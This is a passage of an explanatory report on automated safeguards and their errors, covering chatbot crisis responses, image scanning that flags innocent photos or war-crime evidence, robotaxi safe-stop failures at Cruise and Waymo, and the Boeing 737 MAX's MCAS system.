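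How long chatbots kept repeating the recommendation depended only weakly on how much danger the person was in, and far more on which chatbot they used. On average, chatbots persisted through 4.27 refusals when the person had stated an intention to die and 3.01 when they had expressed only a passive wish to be dead. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner, and in OpenAI's two lines persistence fell by about half. This change may be a deliberate attempt to reduce nagging or an accident of training, and the study does not show which. The study also tested the models through an API with no added instructions, so its results do not reflect banners, model switching or other safeguards in the consumer apps.

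### Missing evidence on what happens to users

None of this research establishes whether a particular response makes people safer. OpenAI counted answers that complied with its policy. Nepal and colleagues used a script in place of a human user, and Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate what they thought a refusal would do. Ajmani and colleagues asked people what they did after talking to an AI, and many had then sought support from others, but the survey had no comparison group and relied on memory.

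*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a randomised trial of a mental health app with a heavily guarded AI model, recorded no serious adverse events. It suggested a follow-up that would remove the guardrails one layer at a time to find out what each contributes. Removing a layer would be hard to justify ethically for people in acute danger. Deaths and suicide attempts are also so rare that a trial would need a very large number of participants to detect a difference.

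Researchers could more easily compare two responses that both seem safe, and measure whether people contact a helpline or a friend, how distressed they are the next day, and whether they leave for a chatbot with fewer safeguards. One obvious response to test is asking the person what makes it hard to call a helpline. Volunteers training to help suicidal people practise asking this, because someone who fears the police needs a different suggestion from someone who has no privacy at home. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues studied urged someone to seek help in 8,818 replies, and asked what made that hard in 173 of them.

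## Image scanning that flags innocent photographs and evidence

When a company wrongly identifies a customer's photograph as child sexual abuse material, it may close the customer's account and send a report that reaches the police. Companies send most of their reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to police in the country concerned. Microsoft identified over 26,000 items of such material on its services in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which collects figures from companies and EU governments.

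US law requires companies to report the abuse images they find and shields them from most lawsuits over those reports. Companies can be fined for failing to report, but most of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the customer.

### Fingerprints and classifiers

The older technique, fingerprint matching, reduces a picture to a short code called a *hash* and compares it with the hashes of pictures that people have already confirmed as abuse. Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies, but perceptual hashes are similar for pictures that look alike, so they can also find copies that someone has cropped or resized.

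The most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is perceptual, and the Commission cites an estimate that it makes at most one false match in 50 billion. Microsoft processed about 9.6 billion items in 2024, so at that rate it should expect one false match every five years or so. But a match shows only that two pictures are the same. If a harmless picture gets onto the list by mistake, the software will keep finding it. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 EU items that its fingerprint matching flagged in 2024, or about 0.5%. (This is a share of flags, whereas the PhotoDNA estimate is a share of comparisons.)

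Fingerprints cannot find new pictures, which are the most likely to show a child who is being abused now. To find those, companies use classifiers trained on labelled examples. Thorn, a non-profit that makes one, says it can be set so that 99% of its flags are right. But that share falls when abuse images are rare, and they made up only 0.00027% of items on Microsoft's services. At the 0.1% false-positive rate that the Commission gives for Thorn's tool, a classifier would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of Microsoft's items a year, hundreds of times the number of abuse images the company found. Human review is therefore much more important for classifiers than for fingerprints.

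### Why a medical photograph is outside the envelope

Fingerprint matching does not flag a photograph that a parent has just taken, because the list of known abuse images contains no copy of it. A classifier goes by what a picture shows, and a close-up of a child's genitals taken for a doctor can look almost the same as an abuse image. The medical photograph is innocent because of who took it, why, and who received it, and the picture contains none of that information.

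Families also keep such photographs private, so developers presumably have few of them to train or test on. The Covid pandemic made these photographs more common by moving medical appointments online. More training data would help a classifier recognise a rash, but the classifier still could not safely exempt everything that looks like a family photograph. *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026), a fact sheet from Germany's federal commissioner against child sexual abuse (UBSKM), estimates that about a quarter of abuse happens within the closest family.

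### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. His wife booked an emergency video consultation, and a nurse asked for photographs so the doctor could look at them beforehand. Kashmir Hill told the father's story in the New York Times article *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), calling him Mark. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared up. But Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google disabled his account two days after he took the photographs.

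A human reviewer should have caught the mistake but confirmed it. Google later told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. According to the digital rights group EFF, Google employees also looked through all of Mark's photographs of family and friends. They flagged a second item, a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

Google's report reached the San Francisco police, who obtained warrants for everything in the account, including Mark's searches, location history and messages. They concluded that there was "no crime committed". The investigator could not reach Mark because his email address and phone number had stopped working when Google closed the account. Mark learned the outcome from a letter in December.

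Mark sent the police finding to Google, which still refused to restore the account. The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* reports that he lost nearly a decade of contacts, emails and photographs. A father in Houston had a similar experience, and the police there cleared him too.

| Stage | What happened | What could have corrected the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | It flagged the new pictures | Very little, since the purpose was not visible |
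| Google's review | A reviewer agreed with the flag | Asking Mark for an explanation, or a paediatrician for an opinion |
| First appeal | Mark explained the infection and Google refused | Checking his explanation with the clinic, with his consent |
| Police investigation | Police found no crime but could not reach Mark | Sending the finding directly to Google |
| Second appeal | Mark supplied the finding and Google refused | Restoring the account |

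Google could have corrected the error at three of these stages without improving the classifier. The second refusal is much harder to defend than the original flag, because the police had examined far more evidence than Google's reviewer and found that no crime had taken place, rather than that they could not prove one. Google is still entitled to set stricter rules than the criminal law, and in other cases the police may close an investigation without clearing the suspect.

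### What the police figures count

Police figures give some idea of how often reports concern lawful pictures. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained the most detailed breakdown and published it in *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). It covers 2020, when Irish police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC.

| Irish police category | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
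| Internet address that police could not trace further | 940 | 22% |
| Child abuse material | 852 | 20% |
| Below the threshold | 606 | 14% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12% |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | 11% |
| Actionable | 409 | 10% |
| Viral | 333 | 8% |
| Self-generated | 75 | 2% |

The police also listed 51 referrals as "adult". The eight categories above add up to 4,192, so the 51 are probably included in one of them, most likely the 471. The police did not define their terms, but they gave examples of content they would not pursue, such as children playing on a beach, nudists and adults. If every referral "below the threshold" or of undetermined age were also lawful, the share of lawful pictures would rise from 11% to 38%. By 2024 the number of reports reaching Ireland had grown to 13,334, and the Commission's data do not show how many were innocent.

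Germany publishes a broader measure, the number of reports that are "criminally relevant" under German law. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), a press release from the interior ministry, the federal police and the abuse commissioner, counts 106,353 relevant reports out of 205,728, which leaves 48% that were not. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, writes that the federal police continue to receive more than 500 reports a day and that about half are still not criminally relevant.

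These reports, which a German member of parliament quoted by Meister calls "false reports", are not necessarily classifier errors. Companies report under US law and their own rules, and German law permits some pictures that US law does not, such as certain consensual images that teenagers make for private use. A classifier can correctly identify such a picture, and German police will still discard the report. Some reports involve no classifier, because they come from fingerprint matches or from other users. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how often classifiers misclassify pictures, though it is a fair measure of the share of reports that take up police time without revealing a crime.

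A report that doesn't lead to a case does not necessarily concern an innocent person. Ireland's 940 untraceable addresses don't show whether the pictures were innocent. Heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that Germany's federal police passed on only about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports. One reason for such a gap between reports and cases is that several reports can concern the same user, as Swedish authorities told the Commission.

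Even a perfect classifier would flag some users who have done nothing wrong, because people can upload illegal images without knowing it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes Mark Russo, an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive, unaware that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he remained locked out for months.

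Correct detection can also turn children into suspects. In Germany in 2025, 15,161 of the 34,819 suspects in cases involving images of child abuse, or about 44%, were under 18. According to the commissioner's fact sheet, many had filmed themselves or forwarded pictures without thinking.

### Mistaken bans at Meta

In the summer of 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation they had not committed. In July, BBC News reported on three people whose accounts Meta restored after the BBC raised their cases with Meta's press office. More than 100 others had contacted the BBC with similar complaints. Meta admitted that it had suspended some Facebook groups because of an error but denied a wider problem.

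These complaints cannot establish how many bans were wrong, since guilty users complain too. But Meta's figures show that it had made mistakes before. In 2023 it acted on about 3.6 million items from EU users that it had classified as abuse material, and reversed about 11,600 of those decisions on appeal. In 2024 it acted on 1.5 million and reversed about 1,800.

Meta divides the reversals by the total to get an error rate, which was 0.12% for 2024. This rate includes a mistake only if the user appealed and won. If the user gave up, or lost the appeal as Mark did at Google, the decision counts as correct. Google's method would also have missed the mistake in Mark's case, because Google counts a flag as false only when its own reviewer rejects it.

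### War crimes that look like extremism

Filters for violent extremism have a similar limitation. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and groups documenting the war in Syria soon found that the system had removed much of their footage. It had detected the violence correctly but could not distinguish videos uploaded to celebrate killings from those uploaded as evidence to help prosecute them.

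A company that lets a video of an execution spread may be helping the killers, but it may destroy evidence if it deletes its only copy. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on videos of executions that had circulated on social media.

For *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 pieces of online content that its reports had cited as evidence and found that 619, or 11%, had disappeared. Some uploaders may have deleted their own material, so filters may not account for all the losses. Platforms were still removing evidence in 2023, when the BBC used test accounts to upload four videos of attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Instagram removed three within a minute. YouTube removed the same three soon afterwards and rejected an appeal explaining that they were evidence of war crimes.

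The filters also prevent harm on a scale that no team of human reviewers could handle. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video within a day, most of them before anyone could view them.

### The victims and offenders that reports reveal

Reports of child abuse images help police find victims, but the statistics make it hard to tell how many. EU countries reported identifying 22,473 child victims in 2024 to the Commission, but 19,344 of those were in Germany, whose figure includes abuse with no connection to the internet. Denmark's count is more useful because it excludes children whom police found by other means. It lists 105 children in 2024, when the country received 10,918 reports. Austria identified 6 children from 18,276 reports. The difference probably reflects how the two countries investigate and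 keep records more than the content of the images.

Convictions are also hard to trace. Sweden recorded 95 convictions connected with NCMEC reports in 2023 and 14 in 2024. The Commission could not establish a clear link between reports and convictions for the EU as a whole, though it concluded that voluntary reporting contributes significantly to protecting children. Bundestag (2025), a German parliamentary paper, states that police already solve a considerable share of cases because of these reports.

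Denmark identified about one child for every 104 reports. If 11% of those reports concerned innocent pictures, as in Ireland, there would be about 11 innocent reports for each child found. Most people would probably accept that if each innocent report led only to a brief, discreet police check, but it is much harder to accept if 11 families lose their email, phone numbers and ten years of photographs.

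Detecting less abuse would also cause harm. Reports to NCMEC fell from about 36 million in 2023 to 20 million in 2024, which NCMEC attributes partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning. There is no reason to think the abuse itself fell by nearly half. It makes more sense to keep looking for these images and reduce the harm that mistakes cause.

### Appeals, preservation and second opinions

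Appeals rarely succeed. Meta's EU users appealed against its decisions on about 76,900 items in 2024, and Meta restored 2.3% of them. Google reinstated 19 accounts after 216 appeals. Nearly all the other users may have been guilty, or reviewers who saw the same picture may have made the same mistake. The Commission could not tell which, because companies did not explain why they had reinstated anyone.

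An appeal is more likely to correct a mistake if the second reviewer has information that the first one lacked. In Mark's case, this could have been a note from the clinic and, later, the police finding. Police could also help by routinely telling NCMEC and the company when they have cleared someone. A company can't always ask the user for an explanation right away, since a warning might prompt a real abuser to destroy evidence, but it can ask once the police have secured what they need.

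Preserving the account's contents is the easiest remedy to justify. Once a company has frozen an account and sent its report, the user can no longer share anything from the account, so deleting the contents prevents almost no further harm. In the threshold formula, M is therefore close to zero and the required probability of guilt is close to 100%. The company should keep the contents locked until the police investigation and any appeal are over. It could also return the phone number and contacts much earlier, which would at least have allowed the investigator to call Mark.

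Fixed time limits for keeping data work poorly because they can expire before a user learns of an investigation. Most of the companies in the Commission's report keep detected material for no more than 12 months, and Meta reported keeping data on appeals for 195 days. Mark learned of his investigation about 300 days after Google closed his account. By the time Hill's article appeared, his best hope of recovering his photographs was the copy the police had obtained with a warrant.

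Preservation also has drawbacks, because victims have good reason to want every copy of their abuse destroyed, and a store of such images needs strict security. But the company can delete a picture as soon as reviewers and police agree that it is illegal, and keep the rest of the account for the appeal. It can also remove war footage from public view while keeping a copy for investigators.

Companies can afford to get a second opinion before deletion, at least for people who appeal. If each of Meta's 76,900 appeals took half an hour, the work would take about 38,000 hours a year, or roughly 21 full-time reviewers. When a child may be in danger, the company should report to NCMEC without waiting for the second opinion. The report should say how the company found the picture and whether a person has looked at it, so that the police know how much checking remains.

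A report to the police can by itself have lasting consequences for an innocent person. Irish police kept the email addresses, screen names and internet addresses of people they had cleared, and conceded that they might have no legal basis for doing so. The police also do not always look at the material before acting. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Germany's federal police had accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, apparently without checking them. The police admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked about it.

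## Robotaxis that stop, pull over or wait for a human

When a driverless taxi breaks down or hits something, its software usually performs a *safe-stop manoeuvre*. This brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a state that engineers consider as safe as the circumstances allow. In most cases the car stops, but the software also has to choose where.

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left the car. The ranking appears in one of two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released after an accident, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. After a mild fault, the car finished its shift or its current trip. After a more serious one, it pulled over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and steered away from places such as junctions. If it had lost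 the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

Pulling over gets the car out of other people's way, but it is safe only if the software has accurate information about what is around the car. Stopping in the lane requires much less information. However, another driver may hit the car, or an ambulance may get stuck behind it.

### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and fled. Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's camera footage and data, measuring time from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

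| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
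| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheels triggers an immediate stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The robotaxi would have had to request braking by the moment she landed, when it was about 21.5 feet from the point of impact, to avoid hitting her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

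The robotaxi had tracked the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. After that it recognised her only intermittently, last doing so about 0.3 seconds before hitting her itself. By then its lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The collision system used the latest tracking data to locate the impact, and wrongly placed her at the side of the car instead of in front.

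Cruise had programmed a milder response for a side impact, in which the robotaxi looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying where it stopped. The car was already in that lane, so even this rule should have kept it where it was. But its digital map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place and moved the car forward.

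The collision system got the pedestrian's location wrong. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this response, because the system already treated every object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as if it were a person.

The car's left side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time it was moving, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A safeguard against mechanical faults therefore ended the harm that the collision safeguard was causing, although neither had identified that someone was under the car.

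### Why staying still would have been safer

Moving a car with someone trapped under it can cause severe injuries beyond those from the first impact. Pulling over normally lowers the chance that another vehicle will hit the stopped car, but it offered almost no benefit here because the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane of a street with a 25 mph limit.

The threshold formula from the first section shows when the safeguard should keep the car still if it is unclear what is underneath. M is the harm of moving with a person underneath, and F is the harm of blocking the lane when nobody is there. If M = 1,000 and F = 1, the car should stay still whenever the chance of a person underneath exceeds about 0.1%. A stationary car is much more dangerous on a fast motorway at night. If that raises F to 100, the threshold rises to about 9%.

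The numbers are invented, but a car that has just hit something the size of a person and can no longer locate it will easily exceed the lower threshold. The software's estimate of the woman's position was too poor to justify moving, even without confirmation that she was underneath.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's service

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of its driving software, in use from October 2021 to October 2023. According to the report, a car that had hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path could pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find when this could happen again. It then updated the collision system and reported that a car with the new software would have stayed still after the 2 October 2023 collision.

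By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, had suspended Cruise's driverless permit. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved after the impact and dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

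Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024), a safety analysis based on the same two investigations. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service, which never again carried passengers in California without a driver.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

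Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it had made the safest choice. These workers advise the software and do not normally steer the car. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that the workers fell behind, leaving cars waiting in the street for an answer.

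The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives figures that Waymo disclosed to the state. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of them the car eventually drove on, and in the other 4%, about 64 cases, someone had to retrieve it.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances." The city's records are consistent with this, as the fire department identified three instances. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Another car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. The city warns that its records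 undercount the disruption because staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo's emergency phone line failed as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but the city received most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, because stopping new rides did not clear the cars already in the street.

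### How a queue forms

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). How often the cars request help is not public. A US senator asked seven companies, and his letter reports that they refused to disclose it (Markey, 2026). Any calculation therefore has to assume a rate.

Suppose that 50 of the 70 workers can serve San Francisco and that each request takes one minute, so they can answer 50 requests a minute. Suppose also that a car stands still until it gets an answer, then drives for a fixed time before sending another request. With 829 cars, the results are roughly as follows.

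| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still at any moment | Time each one stands |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14 | 1 minute |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 329 | 6.6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 579 | 11.6 minutes |

In the third row, the queue grows until only 500 cars are driving, because 500 cars that each send a request every ten minutes produce the 50 requests a minute that the workers can handle. The other 329 cars are stopped. Each waits about 6.6 minutes (329/50), including the minute a worker takes to answer.

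If each car sends a request every ten minutes instead of every 20, the number of stationary cars rises about eightfold. Waymo could have run the service for years without noticing this problem, because the wait hardly changes until the workers reach their limit. Fleet size matters just as much. With half as many cars each sending a request every ten minutes, the workers would keep up and only about 38 cars would be stationary at any moment. This may be why the same checks had worked in smaller outages.

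The real overload must have been shorter or milder than in the third row. At 50 delayed requests a minute, the fleet would have reached 1,593 long stops in about half an hour, but the actual total covers 11 hours. The model is too optimistic, however, in assuming that a car can leave as soon as it has an answer. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker who deals with each car separately may give the right answer to a car that cannot move.

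### When it makes sense to ask a person

The Cruise car acted on a wrong assessment of its situation without requesting human help, while Waymo's cars requested help and caused harm by waiting for it. These cases don't justify a rule that driverless cars should always request help when unsure, or that they should always act without it.

Asking a remote worker for help would have suited the Cruise car well, because only one car needed help and its side camera showed the woman's legs. A person looking at the picture could probably have seen that the car must not move. But the car would have had to stay stopped until someone answered. It began pulling over within a tenth of a second of stopping, faster than any remote worker can react. According to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one remote worker saw and heard the impact, while another saw the car already pulling over.

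If a car had to stay still after hitting a possible pedestrian until a person had checked, it would block a lane for a few minutes each time. Such collisions are rare and usually unconnected, so a small team could respond quickly. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at once, and the number of workers a company needs on an ordinary Saturday is a poor guide to how many it needs then.

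A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance for ten minutes while waiting for a human to confirm how to handle a difficult junction can do a great deal of harm, although a one-minute stop does little. If the car can't get a prompt answer, it needs a second fallback that doesn't rely on human help, particularly since an earthquake could also cut the mobile network. The car could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if its view is clear, or turn away and park outside the traffic lanes. Ideally, it would choose between these options before entering the junction.

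Crossing a dark junction without confirmation is also risky, because a police officer may be directing traffic and the software can misread the officer's signals. Woodard (2026) reports in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* that in November 2026 a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. If Waymo makes its cars less hesitant everywhere to prevent another queue, it may cause more incidents like this one.

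### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change was to start sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively" when they know why the signals are out. In the model, this lengthens the time between requests, which moves the fleet up the table. The change is limited to power cuts, so a broken signal on an otherwise normal street can still lead to a request, which the workers have time to answer.

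At a city hearing in March, Waymo representatives apologised and said the company had also revised its response to power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents. They could not say how many extra staff it had hired, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). They also would not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software. During the power cut, dispatchers had sent two such messages about the burning building, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire engine nearby.

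More staff would help only to a point. In the model, increasing the number of available workers from 50 to 100 eliminates the queue when cars ask for help every ten minutes, but when they ask every five, 329 cars are again standing still. Reducing needless requests is probably cheaper than keeping enough people on duty for the worst day of the decade, but a company still needs some spare staff in case of an emergency that its latest software update does not cover.

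### Emergency vehicles and the regulators' response

The day before the March hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. In July the federal regulator, NHTSA, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failures a "functional insufficiency".

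By that judgement, emergency scenes are among the conditions a city robotaxi should be designed for. A single car may meet few of them in a year, but a large fleet will meet them regularly. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so a situation that arises once in a million miles would occur about four times a week.

California has gone furthest in regulating how companies respond. Since July, new rules have required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The person who answers must know the car's situation, and each car must have a two-way voice link for first responders at the scene. Local officials can now also order companies to keep their fleets out of an emergency area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous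 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

The DMV can also shrink a company's fleet or restrict where and when it operates. Previously its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke the permit, which regulators seldom did because it was so drastic. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency vehicles, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet.

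One gap in the new rules is that they would not cover most of the long stops in the December power cut. Companies must report when a car is *immobilised*, which means that it has stopped in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. About 1,530 of the 1,593 long stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so a regulator who relied on these reports would learn of only about 64 stranded cars.

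In October, California added fines for companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). A car that held up a fire engine for 25 minutes would fall below that limit, although a house can burn down in less time. Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*).

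### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If the company's figure is right, taking the cars off the road because they sometimes block traffic could injure far more people than it protects.

Companies have reported 218 injury crashes, seven of them serious, and two deaths involving automated cars in the United States since 2021. About 40,000 people die on American roads every year, but human drivers cover vastly more miles, so these totals do not show whether automated cars or human drivers are safer.

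Crash figures also leave out patients whose condition worsens because an ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. A good record on ordinary days is weak evidence of how a fleet will perform in a disaster that stops many of its cars at once. In its filing, San Francisco cites the fires after the 1906 earthquake and asks the state to require every robotaxi company to plan and rehearse clearing its cars from evacuation routes.

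## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic override rebuilt to switch itself off

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX is a set of fixed rules, with no machine learning, for tilting part of the tail so that the nose goes down. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to do this repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing then rebuilt MCAS to compare its sensors and switch itself off when they disagree. The regulator published the new logic in detail, so outsiders can examine how a certified safeguard switches itself off.

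### What MCAS was for

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift, but only up to about 17 degrees. Beyond that, the wings lose lift and the aircraft *stalls*, meaning it starts to fall. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes that line up with the airflow, one on each side of the nose.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow, which makes it easier to pull the aircraft into a stall by accident. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains that MCAS corrects this by tilting the *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at the tail, so the pilot has to pull harder to keep raising the nose.

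The MAX does not normally fly at the high angles of attack that MCAS is designed to counter, so MCAS should rarely need to activate. Even occasional sensor faults can therefore make a large share of its activations false.

### The original rules

MCAS worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. (Flaps are panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing.) In the original version, it followed these steps:

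1. It took the angle of attack from one of the two sensors.
2. If the angle exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed, it tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds.
3. If the pilot pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, which also tilt the stabiliser, MCAS stopped.
4. When the pilot released the switches, MCAS waited five seconds. If the reading was still high, it tilted the stabiliser again, regardless of how far it had already moved.
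5. When the reading fell below the threshold, it tilted the stabiliser back.

Activating again is reasonable if the sensor is right, because the aircraft is still too close to a stall. But a faulty sensor can keep reading high however far the nose drops, and the cycle then continues until the pilot stops it. The pilot also has to cancel each activation fully, because cancelling only 2 of every 2.5 degrees leaves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees out of position after five activations. Pulling the column moves the elevators, hinged panels on the back of the stabiliser, but a badly tilted stabiliser can overpower them.

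Pilots could stop MCAS completely with two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric controls. They then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

Boeing originally planned a much weaker system. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2024) describes an early version for high speeds that could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and also checked for a high g-force. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and omitted the g-force check there, so a single faulty vane could trigger a large movement. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its 767 military tanker that compared both sensors, according to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*.

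### Lion Air flight 610

Before the first crash, mechanics replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that a repair workshop had miscalibrated. Investigators showed that the standard installation test detects this kind of error, but they could not confirm that the mechanics had done the test properly. The new sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one.

MCAS also activated falsely on the aircraft's next-to-last flight. That crew noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. The captain briefly turned the electric controls back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again. The crew flew to their destination using the hand wheel. After landing, the captain told an engineer about conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light.

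A different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft on 29 October 2018. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the flight from recorder data. As the nose lifted, the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The captain's speed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. The first officer had to ask air traffic control how high they were.

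When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation but did not fully cancel the last few. By then the first officer was flying, and the recorder measured a force of 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms) on the controls. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

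### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for handling this failure with the cutout switches. It had concluded from the earlier Lion Air flight that an average crew with no warning could work out what was happening. That flight was weak evidence, because the next crew to face the same fault in the same aircraft did not work it out.

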